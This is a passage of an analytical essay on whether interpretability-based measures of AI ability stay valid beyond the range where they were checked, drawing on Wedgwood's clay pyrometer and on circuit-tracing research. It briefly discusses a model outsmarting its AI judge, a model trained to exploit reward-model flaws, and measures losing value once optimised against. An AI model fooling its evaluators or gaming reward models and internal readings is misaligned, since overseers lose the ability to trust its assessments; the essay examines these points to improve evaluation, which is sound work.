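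ARC allows the scoring function to be too slow to use in practice. For example, a program could check whether a delivery route through 60 towns is the shortest by comparing it with every other route. The program would take far too long to finish, but it defines success exactly, so an estimator could in principle be used to estimate how often a system finds the shortest route. But the matching sampling principle doesn't guarantee a quick estimate, because the time it allows depends on how long the scoring program takes to run.

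For many questions, nobody can write even a slow program. Researchers could instead use a judge, such as a group of AI models that examines each output. ARC suggests this for detecting catastrophes, but warns that a model smarter than its judge might find ways to fool it. The judge can also be wrong about good answers. If a system gives good advice 80% of the time, but the judge approves only 60% of its answers because it rejects the most original ones, then even a perfect estimate of the judge's approval rate would be 60%.

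These methods therefore remove the need to run a test, but they still require a scoring rule. They could make premise 3 of the argument for mechanism-based estimates true in a limited sense, because researchers would need a definition of a right answer but not the answer to each question. That doesn't help with conditions A2 and A3 of Marro and colleagues, where people can neither supply a trustworthy answer nor judge the one they get. To estimate the quality of an AI system's advice on pension reform, researchers would need a function that takes a proposal and returns how well it would turn out. If they had one, they could use it to grade the system's proposals directly.

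## Whether an internal measure holds past the range where it was checked

Researchers might do without a scoring rule for the hardest tasks by calibrating an internal measure on abilities they can score and then using it on abilities they can't. This depends on premise 4, that the measure gives an amount and that the amount keeps its meaning outside the range where people could check it. Researchers know what a reading means only because they have compared it with known performance, and they have no known performance to compare it with for abilities they can't score. Another way to measure those abilities would allow the comparison, but it would also make the internal measure unnecessary.

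Physicists face the same problem whenever a new instrument reaches further than the old ones. Jalloh (2024), in *Calibrating The Theory of Model Mediated Measurement*, writes calibration as a function

I = f(T)

where T is the true quantity and I is what the instrument shows. Experimenters work out f on objects whose T they already know, then run it backwards to get T from I. Outside the old range, they have to assume that an error too small to notice in the shared range stays small. Some errors grow with scale, so the assumption can be false. Experimenters normally catch such errors by comparing instruments, which they can't do where only one instrument works.

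### Wedgwood's pyrometer

*Inventing Temperature* (2004), by the philosopher Hasok Chang, studies how scientists extended the temperature scale. NYU's lecture notes on the book, also titled *Inventing Temperature*, begin with a thermometer that failed in extreme cold. Johann Gmelin, who was in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded a temperature of −120 °F and wrote that the thermometer could not be deceived as the senses can. But the mercury had frozen, which happens at about −40 °F. Mercury shrinks when it freezes, so the thermometer still gave a reading, and nothing about it showed that it was wrong.

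Mercury also boils at 673 °F, far below the heat of a pottery kiln. The Royal Society (2023) recounts that the English potter Josiah Wedgwood wanted a thermometer for kilns and first tried judging heat by changes of colour. By 1782 he had switched to measuring how much small pieces of clay shrank. Clay begins to shrink at a low red heat, and Wedgwood believed that it kept shrinking regularly as the heat rose.

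To convert clay degrees into Fahrenheit, Wedgwood had to bridge a gap of several hundred degrees between the boiling point of mercury and the temperature at which clay starts to shrink. He used the expansion of a piece of silver, which he compared with mercury at the lower end and with clay at the upper end. Linda Hall Library's *Josiah Wedgwood* reports that, by his conversion, the clay scale began at about 1,080 °F and each of its degrees equalled 130 Fahrenheit degrees.

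Cast iron melted at 130 on the clay scale. Wedgwood's conversion therefore put its melting point at 1,077 + 130 × 130, or 17,977 °F, which is hotter than the surface of the Sun. The modern value is between 2,100 and 2,190 °F.

The silver bridge was only part of the problem, because even a perfect calibration at the lower end of the clay scale would have given a badly wrong answer at the upper end. By modern values, the scale's zero was at about 1,036 °F, and silver, which melted at 28 on the scale, melts at 1,763 °F. A clay degree therefore equaled about 26 °F between these two points. If Wedgwood had known this and extended the line, he would still have put melting iron at about 4,400 °F. But between melting silver and melting iron, a clay degree equaled only about 4 °F.

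An internal measure of AI ability could fail in the same way. One unit of look-ahead might correspond to 26 rating points among weak chess networks but only 4 among strong ones, and an excellent fit on the weak networks would not reveal the difference.

Linda Hall Library considers the pyrometer very useful despite the bad conversion. A potter who wanted to repeat a successful firing only had to heat the clay until it shrank by the same amount. But the clay didn't always put temperatures in the right order. Wedgwood listed copper as melting at 27 on his scale and silver at 28, although copper's melting point is about 220 °F higher. Other people also found it hard to reproduce the clay pieces.

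### How other instruments exposed the error

Wedgwood's critics had no thermometer they knew to be accurate. They estimated temperatures from the expansion of platinum or air, from how long a hot object took to cool, or from how much ice it melted or how much it warmed water. In Chang's table, their values for the melting point of cast iron range from 1,601 to 3,479 °F.

Each method relied on an assumption that nobody had proved at such temperatures. Platinum might not expand evenly, for example, and a hot object might not give up the same amount of heat for every degree it cools. Chang judges that the rival standards were "as poorly established as Wedgwood's own". Their main advantage was that they roughly agreed with one another. The highest value for iron's melting point was more than twice the lowest, so the methods could not establish the exact figure, but they agreed closely enough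 to show that 17,977 °F was wrong.

The differences between the methods mattered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that measurements can agree because they share a bias. Ten pyrometers made with clay from the same pit would all have given the same wrong melting point for iron, nearly 18,000 °F.

### Testing an internal measure

AI researchers can deliberately recreate Wedgwood's situation by fitting a measure on weak models, using it to predict the abilities of stronger ones, and only then looking at the stronger models' scores. The method based on transcripts of easy tasks did well in tests like this until the first reasoning models appeared. Nobody has run a similar test of whether look-ahead depth predicts playing strength in chess. Probes trained on easy questions have worked on harder ones, but researchers have only tested them on questions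 whose answers they knew.

The hidden range should be at least as wide as the gap researchers eventually want to extrapolate across. A measure that predicts the capabilities of a slightly better model may still fail on a system far more capable than human experts. Several successes are also limited evidence of reliability, because a measure that fails one test in four would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

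Researchers can also require different kinds of measures to agree. Three probes trained on the same doctors' labels could share the same errors, because all of them may have learned what doctors believe. A better combination would be an internal measure, a rating from contests between models, and an experiment on how much faster people work with a system's help. These could all be wrong, but probably for different reasons. If they agree on weak models and diverge on a strong one, at least one has stopped working, although the disagreement doesn't show which.

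Researchers can also check internal measures against one another, if the measures don't all simply rise with model size. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) proposes assessing models by how consistently they apply the same internal reasoning process. A model could apply a bad method consistently, so this measure would be most useful alongside one of the range of problems the method can handle.

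Jalloh suggests checking dimensions, which doesn't require comparing instruments. Two procedures can measure the same physical quantity only if their results have the same dimension, as a length can equal another length but not a mass. This rules out some mistakes, but most abilities have no such dimension. The hypothetical component that carries digits is an exception, because researchers would measure both its span and the network's ability in digits. The power-law exponent of a weight matrix and the quality of medical advice have no such unit in common.

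The most informative test is to change the mechanism and see whether performance changes as the measure predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did something similar with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. The model completed the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which led to "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

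This confirmed a step in the model's reasoning but did not measure an amount. To test a measure of ability, researchers could damage the carrying component in stages, so that it carries across ten digits, then eight, then six, and check whether the longest sums the network gets right shrink to match. The network's size would stay the same, so it could not explain the result.

Researchers might also weaken a superhuman system until its performance falls into the range people can check. If the internal measure then tracked performance as it does in weaker models, that would be evidence that the strong system uses the same mechanism. But it wouldn't show what happens at full strength, where another part of the network might limit performance.

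### New mechanisms and unfamiliar concepts

A stronger system may rely on mechanisms that no earlier model had, though there is some evidence of continuity. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites several studies in which similar circuits recur across models of different sizes. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts and connections that produces a particular behaviour. One example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Ada Byron" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, the induction head makes "Byron" more likely as the next word.

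Continuing a pattern is a basic skill, so its recurrence is weak evidence about the mechanisms behind research mathematics or medical judgment. Some internal properties do change as models improve. Lindsey and colleagues found that features representing a concept the same way across languages were more common in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model. A measure that counted only features tied to one language might have missed this improvement.

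Researchers may not need the mechanism to stay the same if they can tell when it has changed. Suppose disabling a known mechanism removes 90% of the performance of every model used for calibration, but only 40% of a new model's performance on tasks people can still score. The new model must have another way to do those tasks, and researchers should stop trusting the old measure. This test would not detect a new mechanism that the model used only on tasks too hard to score.

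We may also be unable to recognise the concepts a stronger system uses. Sharkey and colleagues give examples of systems that do ordinary tasks in odd ways, such as image models that identify a fish by the fingers of the person holding it. People can recognise that trick once it is pointed out. Recognising what a network uses to predict a protein's structure from its sequence is likely to be harder, because people can't do the task themselves.

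Lindsey and colleagues try to avoid this problem by decomposing the network first and labelling the parts afterwards, so they don't have to guess its concepts in advance. Some of the mechanisms they found surprised them, and they expect guessing to become harder as models improve. A measure can also work when the concepts it uses have no names, as the grandmasters' lessons from AlphaZero showed. Unfamiliar concepts are therefore a manageable problem when the aim is only to show that a system has an ability, but a much more serious one when the aim is to rule an ability out, because the dangerous part could be among those nobody recognised.

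### When the measure becomes a target

A trusted measure that is easy to run would tempt developers to train models to score well on it, and that training could make a previously accurate measure misleading. In the addition example, training that rewarded a wider span could produce a component that spans 50 digits in a network that still fails at nine digits.

Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that had been deliberately trained to get high scores from reward models, which score answers during training, by exploiting flaws in their scoring. The training material included a fictional study of the reward models' biases, such as favoring chocolate in recipes. When asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". A feature representing the biases was active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the conversation format.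 Suppressing the bias features changed the soup answer to "vegetables".

In this case, looking inside the model helped reveal what had gone wrong. But the training had rewarded the model's answers, not its internal readings. If developers trained a model on those readings, the evidence might disappear too.

Keeping the measure out of training and repeating the intervention tests on every new model may not be enough to keep it reliable, because developers also choose between designs. If a company builds 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest reading, it has optimised for the measure without training on it. Outside evaluators with access to the model's internals could help by keeping some of their measures secret.

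### "At least this much" and "no more than this"

The Texas experiment supports the claim that the model can find the state before finding the capital. Lindsey and colleagues call findings like this existence proofs. Such findings show that a mechanism operates in a particular case, even when little is known about the rest of the network. Some caution is still necessary because a later part of the network can override a correct result, as happened in Leela's forgotten puzzles.

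To show an upper limit on what a model can do, researchers would have to know that nothing else in the network could help. On the Dallas question, the model used both a path through Texas and direct connections from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues found several routes working in parallel on almost every prompt.

How much a failed search proves depends on how often the search would find a mechanism that is there. Suppose researchers think a model has a 50% chance of having a dangerous ability, and their method would find the mechanism in a quarter of the models that have it. If they find nothing, the probability falls only to 43%. If the method would find it in 95% of those models, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5%. Lindsey and colleagues think that if they searched a model with their present methods and found no problems, that would be only very modest evidence that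 the model is safe.

### How complete the explanations are

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in those examples they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain where the gaps come from. They trained a set of features to stand in for the parts of a language model that process information at each word. For a smaller test model with 18 layers, the largest set predicted the same next token as the original model in 50% of cases. They tested it only where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence, so the figure excludes the easiest predictions.

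To study one prompt, the researchers add correction terms that make the stand-in's output match the original exactly. These terms contain whatever the features missed, and nobody can interpret them. The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it can show what information moved from one word to another but not why. The full diagram of influences is too large to read, so the researchers typically cut the number of parts by a factor of ten and accept a 20% loss in the behaviour explained. That trade is sensible for understanding one answer, but it is a problem for setting an upper bound on an ability, because the missing 20% could contain that ability.

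Results from 2026 are better in small models. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model built so that few of its neurons are active at once, which makes it easier to analyse. The model assigns a 98% probability to "eat" as the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The researchers look for a circuit that still produces the right word when they switch off every other neuron. For 14 of 15 further prompts, they found a circuit of no more than 50 neurons that reproduced at least 95% of the model's behaviour. The median circuit had 12 neurons.

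These explanations are small, but each covers only one prompt in a model that writes simple children's stories. We can't use a circuit that accounts for "eat" to estimate the limits of what the same model can do with another sentence. It also may not be the only circuit that could produce that word. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) discusses evidence that several different circuits in one network may produce equivalent behaviour.

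The usual way of finding circuits can hide this variety. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) explains that standard methods score each connection's importance on many examples of a task, average the scores, and return a single circuit. Suppose a network does 95% of its sums by a crude method and the hardest 5% by a much better one. The average scores would mostly reflect the crude method, so researchers who relied on the resulting circuit would underestimate what the network can do.

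Circuits are also poor at explaining failures, which matter most for an upper bound. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared circuits' answers with the full model's, both when the model was right and when it was wrong. Many circuits closely matched the model's right answers but missed most of its errors. Suppose a model gets 90 questions out of 100 right, and its circuit gives the same answer on all 90 but on only two of the other ten. The circuit agrees with the model 92% of the time, yet it explains almost nothing about where the model's ability ends. Zhang and colleagues consider reproducing the model's exact errors a necessary but not sufficient test of an explanation.

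*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) sets a stricter standard, which is that a full explanation should be an algorithm that does essentially what the network does, from input to output. The researchers split a language model's weights into simpler parts and traced how these parts influence one another on particular inputs. They acknowledge that their explanations fall short, because nobody could calculate the model's answer from the resulting diagram without running the original model.

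Even a working diagram for every tested prompt would not establish an upper bound on an ability, since the ability might appear only on a prompt nobody has tried. Ameisen and colleagues also examined the connections between features that hold across all prompts. They could use these to understand how the model adds small numbers, a task whose answers anyone can check. But the connections were often harder to interpret than the diagrams for single prompts, because many of them reflect interference between unrelated features.
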